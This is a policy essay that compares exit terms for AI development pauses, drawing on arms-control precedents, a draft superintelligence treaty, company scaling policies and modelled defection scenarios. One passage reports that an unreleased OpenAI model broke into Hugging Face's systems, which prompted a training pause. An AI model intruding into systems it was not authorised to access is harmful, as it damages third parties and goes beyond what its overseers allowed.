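In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Europe that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. For more than four years, the United States responded within the treaty. The two sides met in the treaty's verification commission, and in 2017 the United States sanctioned Russian companies and began researching a comparable missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested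 one. Russia went on to deploy its missile.

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it sixty days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia announced its own suspension the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

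The suspension did nothing to preserve the treaty and in effect began the withdrawal. It freed both countries from the ban six months early, and neither used those months to negotiate seriously. The milder measures before it had failed too, probably because Russia valued the missile more than avoiding those measures. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large arsenal of such missiles, so the United States might have left even if Russia had returned to full compliance. After the treaty ended, Russia offered a moratorium on deploying these missiles.

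With only three cases, any pattern is tentative. The naval powers were responding together to a country outside their agreement, and they still wanted the same thing from one another. In the other two cases, the dispute was between members, and at least one major member no longer valued the agreement. Members can more easily use a partial response to adjust an agreement to new circumstances than to persuade a government to want it again. A pause should therefore be more likely to survive AI progress by a country outside it than a breach by the United States or China.

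### The timetable in the draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets much shorter deadlines than any of these precedents. Under Article XI, a party that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows 10 days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council for help or for an inspection. If the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

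A large cluster of chips could pass the draft's training limit before even these deadlines expire. If 300 H100 chips need 100 days to reach the limit, 10,000 need about three. With 100,000 chips, a state could reach about 21 times the limit in the five days it has to explain itself and the one day before inspectors arrive. The draft's main protection against this is to station inspectors permanently wherever there are many chips. The dispute procedure would mostly matter for hidden sites, which are likely to be smaller.

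The slowest step, agreement by the Council, has no deadline. The Council must reach consensus before it can order an inspection or decide that a violation occurred, so either of the two most important parties, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own territory. If the Council does find a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. This is a sensible range of penalties, but both countries could avoid all of them by blocking the finding.

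Under Article XII, which allows those actions, a party with credible evidence can act without the Council's prior approval, even to attack a data centre. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and a state that attacked wrongly could block that review too if it sat on the Council. The action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or once the attacking state itself decides that the threat has passed.

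The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate, but one of its definitions works against proportionality by stating that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A laboratory that exceeded the limit by 5 percent through an accounting error would be presumed to have the same aim as a secret national programme. The drafters presumably wanted to stop cheats from claiming innocent motives. A margin for small overruns, with a lighter penalty, would make the presumption safer.

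The draft also requires a party that discovers a forbidden training run on its own territory to stop and report it, but offers no leniency in return. A government that could face sanctions or worse for a mistake by one of its companies would be tempted to hide it, so a party that reports promptly should face at most extra monitoring.

### Answering a training run that nobody can undo

Protective action is most useful while a forbidden training run is still going on. Once the model exists, destroying the data centre would limit how widely the violator could use it, but a copy could survive elsewhere. The other parties would then need a response that offsets the violator's advantage without ending the pause.

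One possible response is to raise the cap temporarily. If a cheat trained a model with four times the permitted computing power, the other parties could each train one at the same level. This would remove much of the cheat's lead, and it is the closest equivalent to the naval protocol of 1938. But in a ten-party pause, it could result in ten dangerous models instead of one. The cap could later return to its old level, but the models and the lessons from training them would remain.

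Raising the cap in response to a breach is also very sensitive to false alarms. With ten parties and a single check, monitoring would produce an average of 2.4 mistaken accusations a year. If each one let the parties double the cap, and nobody lowered it again, 2.4 doublings would raise it more than fivefold in a year, even if nobody had cheated. With two independent checks, a mistaken doubling would happen about once in twenty years. The parties should also match only what inspectors have confirmed, since rumours of a rival's programme tend to become exaggerated.

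Losing access to new chips is easier to reverse, and the proportional rule fits fairly well here. Suppose ten parties may each receive 10,000 new chips a quarter, and inspectors find that one has used 5,000 undeclared chips. With the factor of 1.2 from the earlier example, its next allowance falls by 5,400, to 4,600, and each of the other nine receives 10,600. Total supply stays the same, and the other parties gain by enforcing the penalty. If the accusation proves false, they can return the missing chips in the next quarter.

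Under this penalty, the cheating party keeps the forbidden model but can do less with it, because running a model for millions of users or on large research projects takes many chips.

The cheat could also share the model with the other parties, as a returning member might. Sharing it would remove most of the danger if the parties mainly fear that one country will dominate the rest, but would multiply it if they fear that the model might escape human control or help terrorists. The others would also have to trust the cheat to hand over its best model and not an older one.

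A compromise would be to put the model under joint seal in a monitored data centre and let the other parties study it there to prepare their defences. They would learn what the cheat had achieved without taking copies home. The cheat would have to cooperate, so they would probably have to offer it something, such as an earlier return to the full chip allowance.

### Matching the response to the evidence

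Responses that are harder to reverse should require stronger proof. A freeze on chip deliveries could begin as soon as one check indicated a violation. At the 2 percent error rate, each party would face a mistaken freeze about once every four years, which governments might accept if it was short and they received the delayed chips later. Any increase in the training cap should wait until a second check, using different evidence, has confirmed the violation.

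The reversed veto in the Iran deal could solve the problem of Council members judging themselves. A chip freeze could start when the inspectors report a breach and continue unless the whole Council agreed to lift it, so the accused state could not block it. But this would let an accuser prolong a baseless freeze by refusing to lift it, so the freeze should end after thirty days unless the second check has confirmed the breach. The European governments hesitated for years partly because their only penalty was so large, and they might have used a smaller one sooner.

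The consultation before a higher cap takes effect also needs a deadline. The three months in the 1936 treaty would be too long for AI, but an immediate increase would leave no time to agree on a common figure, so each government would choose its own. Two weeks might be enough if the parties had settled the formula in advance. If the violator kept cheating after that, the others could withdraw after the short delay that applies to betrayed members.

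These measures would work much better against most members than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. A freeze on deliveries would take a long time to hurt either country, and neither would readily hand over a model. If one of them committed a breach, the other's most forceful peaceful response would probably be to train a comparable model, which would weaken the pause even if everyone kept to the new limit.

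## Exit terms in company pledges and informal moratoria

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing an agreement. Each government announced its own promise and conditions, as AI companies do now. No treaty defined a breach or set a notice period, so each government decided for itself when its promise had ended.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

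On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but it reserved the right to resume if the Western powers continued. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin their own, which went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The suspension could continue year by year if the talks produced working inspections and progress on disarmament.

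The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, tested again on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower announced on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would not resume tests for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. An automatic lapse clause would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

The United States later extended its promise not to test to the end of 1959. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that from the new year the country would consider itself free to resume testing, but would announce any resumption in advance. American weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The United States was free to test again because its promise had expired, not because of a Soviet test. It still promised to give notice, but set no minimum notice period.

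The Soviet Union had set a different condition in August 1959, when it pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. It did not make clear whether that included France, which was not at the Geneva talks. France exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet officials warned that tests by a NATO member could force them to resume, but the Soviet Union did not test for eighteen months after the first French explosion. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, it announced that it would resume testing, citing the French explosions and Western military preparations. It tested two days later.

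Moscow could argue that its condition had failed, since France had openly tested nuclear weapons. But it had tolerated all four French tests, the latest for four months, and the Berlin crisis better explains the timing of its exit. A list of countries in the pledge would have settled whether France counted, and a deadline for invoking an event, perhaps sixty days, would have stopped Moscow from keeping the tests in reserve as an excuse.

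### What each side had prepared

The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests by early November 1961. One of them, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons and is still the largest man-made explosion. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had passed him a note objecting. The Soviet Union was therefore preparing to test for at least seven weeks while its diplomats were still negotiating a ban.

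The Americans had prepared less, although scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments during the moratorium with nuclear yields so small that the government did not count them as weapons tests. The United States tested underground in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. The delay was partly political, because President Kennedy had first proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. He also said in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He ruled out another moratorium without inspections.

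The American restart time was therefore two weeks for one kind of test and nearly eight months for another. An AI company's restart time would also depend on the work it was resuming. It could resume adjusting an existing model within days, but might need months to restart a frontier training run if the team had moved to other work. The other governments missed the preparations for nuclear tests but could detect a large explosion almost immediately. In an AI pause, they might fail to detect the training run as well as the preparations.

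In August 1963, after the collapse, the same three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, this time with a formal exit clause.

### Two conditional offers from Russia

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in any region until similar American missiles appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer, saying Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729. In 2020 President Putin proposed mutual inspections to settle the dispute, but the two sides never agreed on any.

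On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound. It cited American launchers in the Philippines and Australia, and plans to station missiles in Germany. Outsiders could check the main facts, including that the United States had sent a Typhon launcher to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there. But Russia had not said in its promise whether a launcher sent for an exercise counts as having "appeared" in a region, so that point was open to dispute.

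Russia's own conduct makes the trigger less convincing. Putin called for production of intermediate-range missiles in June 2024, and that November, more than eight months before the announcement, Russia fired a new one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It therefore had a missile ready by the time it judged that its condition had failed. Russia might reply that it had promised only not to deploy such missiles, which shows how much a state can do within a narrowly worded pause.

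The second offer concerned New START. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired on 5 February 2026, as long as the United States did the same. The limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. President Trump at first called it a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he said he would rather have experts work on a new and better treaty. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits while the United States did. If Moscow keeps to Putin's original term, that restraint ends in February 2027.

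Neither government could easily show that the other had exceeded the limit. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia stopped sharing data in 2023. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile, and adding warheads to existing missiles is the quickest way to exceed the limit. Lavrov's condition includes a clear number, but a government that wanted to leave could claim the other had passed it, and outsiders could not easily disprove the claim.

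### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted dangerous capabilities into levels and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

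The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version was more permissive. Anthropic could reduce its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

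In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy instead of using either exit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company had changed its mind about what a lone pause would achieve, and by its own account no competitor had triggered the change.

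Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite partly by noting, correctly, that earlier versions had already reserved a right to revise the policy. The insurance argument for easy exit supports such a right for a single firm too. If every revision counted as a broken promise, companies would publish only promises they were sure never to regret.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people treat the pause as firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives them some support, because it introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic had dropped that commitment. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*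 (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months.

Karnofsky makes the stronger case on whether Anthropic followed its own rules, but the critics are right that those rules gave little protection to anyone else. A rival that had paused in reliance on the 2023 promise would have had no warning and no grounds for complaint.

Smaller revisions to a pledge can also be hard for outsiders to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that its third level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic said that the dangers it was guarding against did not depend much on an insider stealing the model. This may well be correct, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had dropped the requirement because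 it was unnecessary or because it was hard to meet.

### What Appendix A promises

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, links the two through three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of these commitments can require a delay.

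| Situation once highly capable models are close | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
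| At least one close competitor lacks such an argument, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other two, and it probably describes the most likely situation. If four competitors are close to the threshold and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having good protections that Anthropic can confirm, all four would qualify only about 41 percent of the time. Requiring all of them to qualify sets a participation threshold of 100 percent, so the least careful competitor can release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

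The remaining commitment applies when one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a year at double speed has to multiply it by about 81.

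Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under the first version, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. In July the company specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up. AI could therefore be doing most of a laboratory's research while the appendix still required no delay. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

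### Who decides, and how quickly

Anthropic judges all of this itself. The policy's appendix warns that the company will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and must use its best judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board members, must also approve.

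Outsiders would learn about such a decision mainly from the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These must compare the company with its competitors if that comparison influenced the decision. A report on highly capable models needs outside review only if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version or the Trust asks for a review. A separate annual audit covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were sound.

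Anthropic can also change the policy, including the appendix, with no required notice period. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes it on or before the day it takes effect. Readers can easily find each revision afterwards in the changelog.

Another weakness of the commitment in the first row of the table is that it binds Anthropic only while the company is well ahead, so Anthropic has to gain a large lead before it applies. Amodei has argued that a careful company raises standards across the industry more effectively when it leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that racing for this purpose induces others to race too. If so, racing to gain the lead that the commitment requires also shortens the time before a competitor catches up and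 ends the commitment.

### OpenAI's clause for lowering its safeguards

The safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) apply by default, but OpenAI may loosen them in a tracked risk area if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

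The two companies' pledges therefore work differently when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. Anthropic's conditional commitments do not bind it, because they apply only if there is strong evidence, while OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has firm evidence that allows it to relax them. OpenAI's arrangement is better for anyone relying on the promise.

OpenAI's clause works like a weaker form of the naval escalator clauses, since a company may relax its safeguards only in response to another company and may not go as low as that company has. But the requirement to stay more protective than the other company is weaker than it seems. Suppose three companies score 90, 70 and 30 for their safeguards on some agreed scale, and the two more careful ones both have OpenAI's clause. Each could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the third. Only the condition about overall risk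 would prevent this, and each company could argue that its own relaxation adds little to a danger that already exists.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four conditions, because a company that invokes the clause has to say so. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard without such an announcement, outsiders would know that it was either not using a competitor's conduct as its justification or breaking its own rule.

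The clause may no longer apply. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the framework and linked to the 2025 update. On 18 November, OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety over a model's whole life, according to InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026). It is therefore safe to treat the 2025 clause as OpenAI's policy until early September 2026, and after that only if the new framework preserves it.

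### The pauses companies have taken

OpenAI had published the trigger for its August 2026 pause in advance. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest frontier run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

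Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced on 30 November, had no such trigger. Amodei described it as proactive and not a response to any incident. The company can extend the six-week minimum if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders cannot tell how much progress would satisfy it. The company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

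Journalists disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson described a pause in the model's release, but the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that Amodei meant pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. The difference matters because anyone can see a release, but only people inside the company, or evaluators it has let in, can see when pretraining starts.

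Neither pause depended on what competitors did, so neither could set off a cascade by ending. A pledge for AI researchers proposed in May 2026 would run for a fixed number of months, so anyone could tell an expiry from an early exit by the date. Checking whether a researcher was keeping the pledge would be harder, since most of the work happens inside companies. A fixed term also doesn't settle what happens after it ends, as was the case when the American promise expired at the end of 1959.

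### Why the companies have not simply signed an agreement

Competition law is one reason companies' promises refer only vaguely to other companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without considering whether it had good effects. A joint promise not to train or sell better models could look very much like such an agreement. Companies risk fines of up to $100 million, individuals risk up to ten years in prison, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

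A safety motive is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of cheap engineering. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different. Agreed standards for testing or security have a better chance than a cap on training, which is much closer to the engineers' ban, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

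Each company may slow down on its own, even after watching the others. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that would bind them all. It is less clear whether a chief executive may publicly offer to slow down if rivals do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using an earnings call to invite its main rival to end a price war.

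Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that the companies can coordinate, but Europe has no authority that could grant one, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Since 2004, European companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law, and they cannot apply for an exemption. The US Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not currently intend to challenge a plan, but that would not prevent a private lawsuit or a challenge by a future administration, so a secure waiver would have to come from Congress.

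The legal risk discourages precise exit terms. A clause that releases all five companies if one resumes training would be well drafted, but it would also be strong evidence of an agreement. Lawyers would prefer each company to promise separately and judge for itself what the others are doing, as in Appendix A. If legislators want clearer terms, they will have to either permit the agreement or write the limit into law.

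### Telling a triggered exit from a change of mind

Suppose a company promises not to train above a stated limit while four named competitors stay below it, and an outside evaluator publishes a monthly report. In March the company starts a training run above the limit. If the evaluator had already reported that one of the four was over the limit, the exit term allowed the run. If the company had first amended its promise, it changed its mind. If neither had happened, it broke the promise.

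None of the informal promises above makes it as clear whether its exit condition has been met. Moscow did not specify whose tests counted, and nobody could verify how many warheads the two countries had loaded on their missiles. Under its appendix, Anthropic itself judges who counts as a competitor and how good their protections are. OpenAI's clause comes closest, because the company has to announce that it is using the clause and share information supporting its claim to be safer than the competitor.

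The arrangement depends mainly on the evaluator's report, and evaluators now have some of the access they need. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given several outside organisations the same kind of access as its employees. One of them is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If evaluators published their findings separately, each company could respond on its own, which would also reduce the antitrust risk. A common measure of capability would help define the limit. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

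A pledge also has to prevent the company from weakening it with immediate effect. For example, any amendment that weakened the pause could take effect only after ninety days and not apply to a pause already under way. The company could still repeal that rule unless a contract or statute made it binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to their safety framework, but a competitor deciding whether to stay paused needs that explanation before the change.

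Evaluators can report only on companies that let them in. If a Chinese laboratory refused, the other companies could test its models only after release, weeks or months after training had ended. A company that wanted to leave the pledge sooner would have to rely on rumours or its own intelligence. Outsiders could not verify its claim, even if it were true, so a pledge should treat such an exit as a change of mind and make the company wait the full ninety days.

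## Testing four exit designs against four kinds of defection

An exit rule that works well when a government leaves openly may work poorly when one cheats. Testing several rules against the same events shows where each one fails.

Suppose ten states have joined a pause. Two large parties each own 40 percent of the members' AI computing power. The other eight own 2.5 percent each and have no frontier laboratory. A violation goes unnoticed for three months, and inspectors need another month to confirm it. Governments take a month to decide how to answer another party's open notice. A large party needs four months to restart frontier training, and it may begin preparing before it is legally free to train. Every party obeys the exit terms unless the event being tested involves breaking them. Those terms are the only remedy, so nobody imposes sanctions or attacks a data centre.

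Under the Washington rule, any party's notice ends the pause for all ten two years later. The surrender rule, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing party gives up its large chip clusters under supervision. The four-month rule follows Finke and lets a party leave after citing extraordinary events, which it judges for itself. The combined clause reads:

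> Any party may leave on twelve months' notice. Until it leaves, it must admit inspectors and may not add chips. If one check indicates that a party is training above the cap, its deliveries of new chips stop for up to thirty days. If a second check confirms that anyone, member or not, is training above the cap, every other party may immediately train up to the confirmed level until the violation stops. The pause ends for everyone once the parties still observing it own less than 70 percent of the signatories' AI computing power. A party in confirmed breach drops out of that count after six months.

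With this floor, either large party can end the pause by leaving, but the small parties cannot. Chips bought by outsiders do not count.

The table shows how many months a compliant large party must stay below the cap while someone else trains above it. A pause survives "in name only" if just the eight small parties still observe it.

| Event | Washington rule | Surrender rule | Four-month rule | Combined clause |
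|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large party gives open notice | 0 months; ends for all | 0 months; survives among nine | 1 month; in name only | 0 months; ends for all |
| Inspectors catch a large party above the cap | 28 months; ends for all | 16 months; in name only | 8 months; in name only | 4 months; survives if the cheat stops within six months |
| A non-party reaches the cap and keeps going | 28 months; ends for all | 16 months; in name only | 8 months; in name only | 4 months; survives with a higher cap |
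| An alarm proves false | 0 months; survives | 0 months; survives | 0 months; survives | 0 months; survives |

### A new government leaves openly

The Washington rule releases all ten parties in month 24. The combined clause releases them in month 12, because the remaining parties own only 60 percent of the computing power. Under the four-month rule, the departing party can train from month four, but the other large party takes a month to decide and must wait until month five.

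Only the surrender rule preserves a meaningful pause. By month 12 the departing party has no large clusters, so the other nine parties have little reason to follow it. Even if it rebuilt at the fastest speed achieved so far, it could not race before month 16. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual lead time for a $3 billion data centre at one to two years, which would delay racing until between months 24 and 36. But the rule works only if the departing government, which came to power wanting to leave, hands over its data centres first.

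The zeros in this row also depend on the departing party being honest. If it secretly starts training on the day it gives notice, the other large party waits 24 months under the Washington rule, 16 under the surrender rule, five under the four-month rule and four under the combined clause.

A long notice period also gives everyone time to add computing power, which would make any later race faster. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, projects that computing power will grow about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Kokotajlo's team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. On those figures, a race that began after 24 months' notice would start with 25 times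 as much computing power as one that began immediately, and would go more than nine times as fast. With twelve months' notice, it would go about three times as fast. The Washington rule gives governments the longest time to negotiate, but without a limit on new chips it also leads to the fastest race if they fail.

### A party cheats, or an outsider catches up

Discovering and confirming the violation takes four months under every rule. The notice period then adds 24 months under the Washington rule, 12 under the surrender rule and 4 under the four-month rule, while the combined clause adds no further delay.

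Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. A cheat could complete three such runs before the Washington rule released anyone. Eight months is slightly too short for one such run, although a shorter run could finish before anybody noticed it.

The surrender rule also takes the betrayed party's chips, so at normal construction times that party could not race until between months 28 and 40, and it would probably choose not to leave.

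The combined clause permits exit in half the time the four-month rule takes, but the betrayed party can restart only one month sooner because it needs four months to prepare. It starts preparing in month three, when it learns of the violation, and is ready in month seven under either design, but the four-month rule makes it wait until month eight. The combined clause would let it restart the full four months sooner if it could prepare within a month, and no sooner if preparation took five months or more.

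An outsider that has to build a data centre first may give more warning than a cheat. If construction took four months and members could act when it started, each wait in that row would be four months shorter, and under the combined clause members could match the outsider from its first day of training.

### The alarm is false

In this event nobody races, and the second check clears the accused party after a month. A nervous government may already have given notice, but it can still cancel. It would have 23 months left to do so under the Washington rule, eleven under the surrender rule and three under the four-month rule. Under the Washington rule, every party that gave notice has to cancel it, or the pause still ends for all ten.

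Under the combined clause, the innocent party loses up to a month of chip deliveries. At the earlier average of 2.4 false alarms a year, deliveries to one party or another would stop for about a fifth of the time.

### Where the combined clause does worse

A more serious problem arises if the second check wrongly agrees with the first, which happens about once every 19 months on average when the two checks share some of their errors. Under the combined clause, the other nine parties could then immediately train above the cap while the innocent party remained bound. The other rules leave at least four months to find the mistake before anyone may train above the cap. Waiting two weeks after confirmation would give the accused party some time to prove its innocence and would delay the response to a real violation only slightly.

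The combined clause also takes longer than the four-month rule to release a betrayed party completely. From month four, the betrayed party can match the cheat, but only up to the level that inspectors have confirmed. If the cheat keeps training larger models, the others need a new confirmation for each increase. If the cheat has not stopped by month ten, the pause lapses, but the four-month rule would have released the betrayed party in month eight.

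When a large party leaves openly, the combined clause ends a pause that the surrender rule might have saved. It also releases the eight small parties, even if they would prefer to continue.

If a small party trains above the cap, both large parties may train up to the same level, although a country with 2.5 percent of the computing power could do much less with its model than they could with theirs. The drafter could make the freeze on a small party's chips the only response to its breach.

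The combined clause's effect on cheating is less clear. A government in a hurry can avoid a twelve-month wait by cheating, while under the four-month rule it would avoid only four months. But it gains only four months before the others may respond, instead of eight under the four-month rule. A government that needs only a short head start would be more tempted to cheat under the combined clause, while one that needs at least six months would be less tempted.

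### How likely each event is

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the proposal's co-authors, reports an estimated chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. It puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20 percent.

If open exits and discovered cheating occurred in that ratio of five to two, the average wait would be 8 months under the Washington rule, 4.6 under the surrender rule, 3 under the four-month rule and 1.1 under the combined clause. The estimates are personal judgements about a different agreement, and a deal can degrade without anyone giving notice. But the combined clause has the shortest average wait at any ratio that includes some cheating. If nobody ever cheats, three of the four rules tie at zero.

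### How the size of the hidden site and the cap matter

A three-month detection lag is plausible only for a fairly large site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. With deliberate concealment, even a site with 100,000 chips might escape notice.

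A site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably find, could in three months carry out more than 30 times the training that the draft treaty allows. Inspectors would also struggle to visit every possible site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between roughly 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide have room for at least 1,000 of these chips. The draft treaty allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. Even if there were only 1,325 sites, all in the ten member countries, inspecting them would take more than six years.

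A longer detection lag would make the choice between the four rules less important, though their order would stay the same. If inspectors took two years to detect cheating, the waits would be 49 months under the Washington rule, 37 under the surrender rule, 29 under the four-month rule and 25 under the combined clause.

A lower cap could make all these waits less dangerous. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes setting the permitted level of AI so low that a skilled, well-funded group would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Its author considers that estimate uncertain and wants the true figure to be at least one year. A large party that still had its chips could restart in time under any of the four rules if it had three years, but only under the four-month rule or the combined clause if it had one. Such a cap would be demanding, since the essay's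 author would destroy the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6.

### What would reverse the ranking

The combined clause ranks first only if a defector needs months to gain a decisive lead. Forethought describes how this condition could fail during a long slowdown. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it could take as little as a day.

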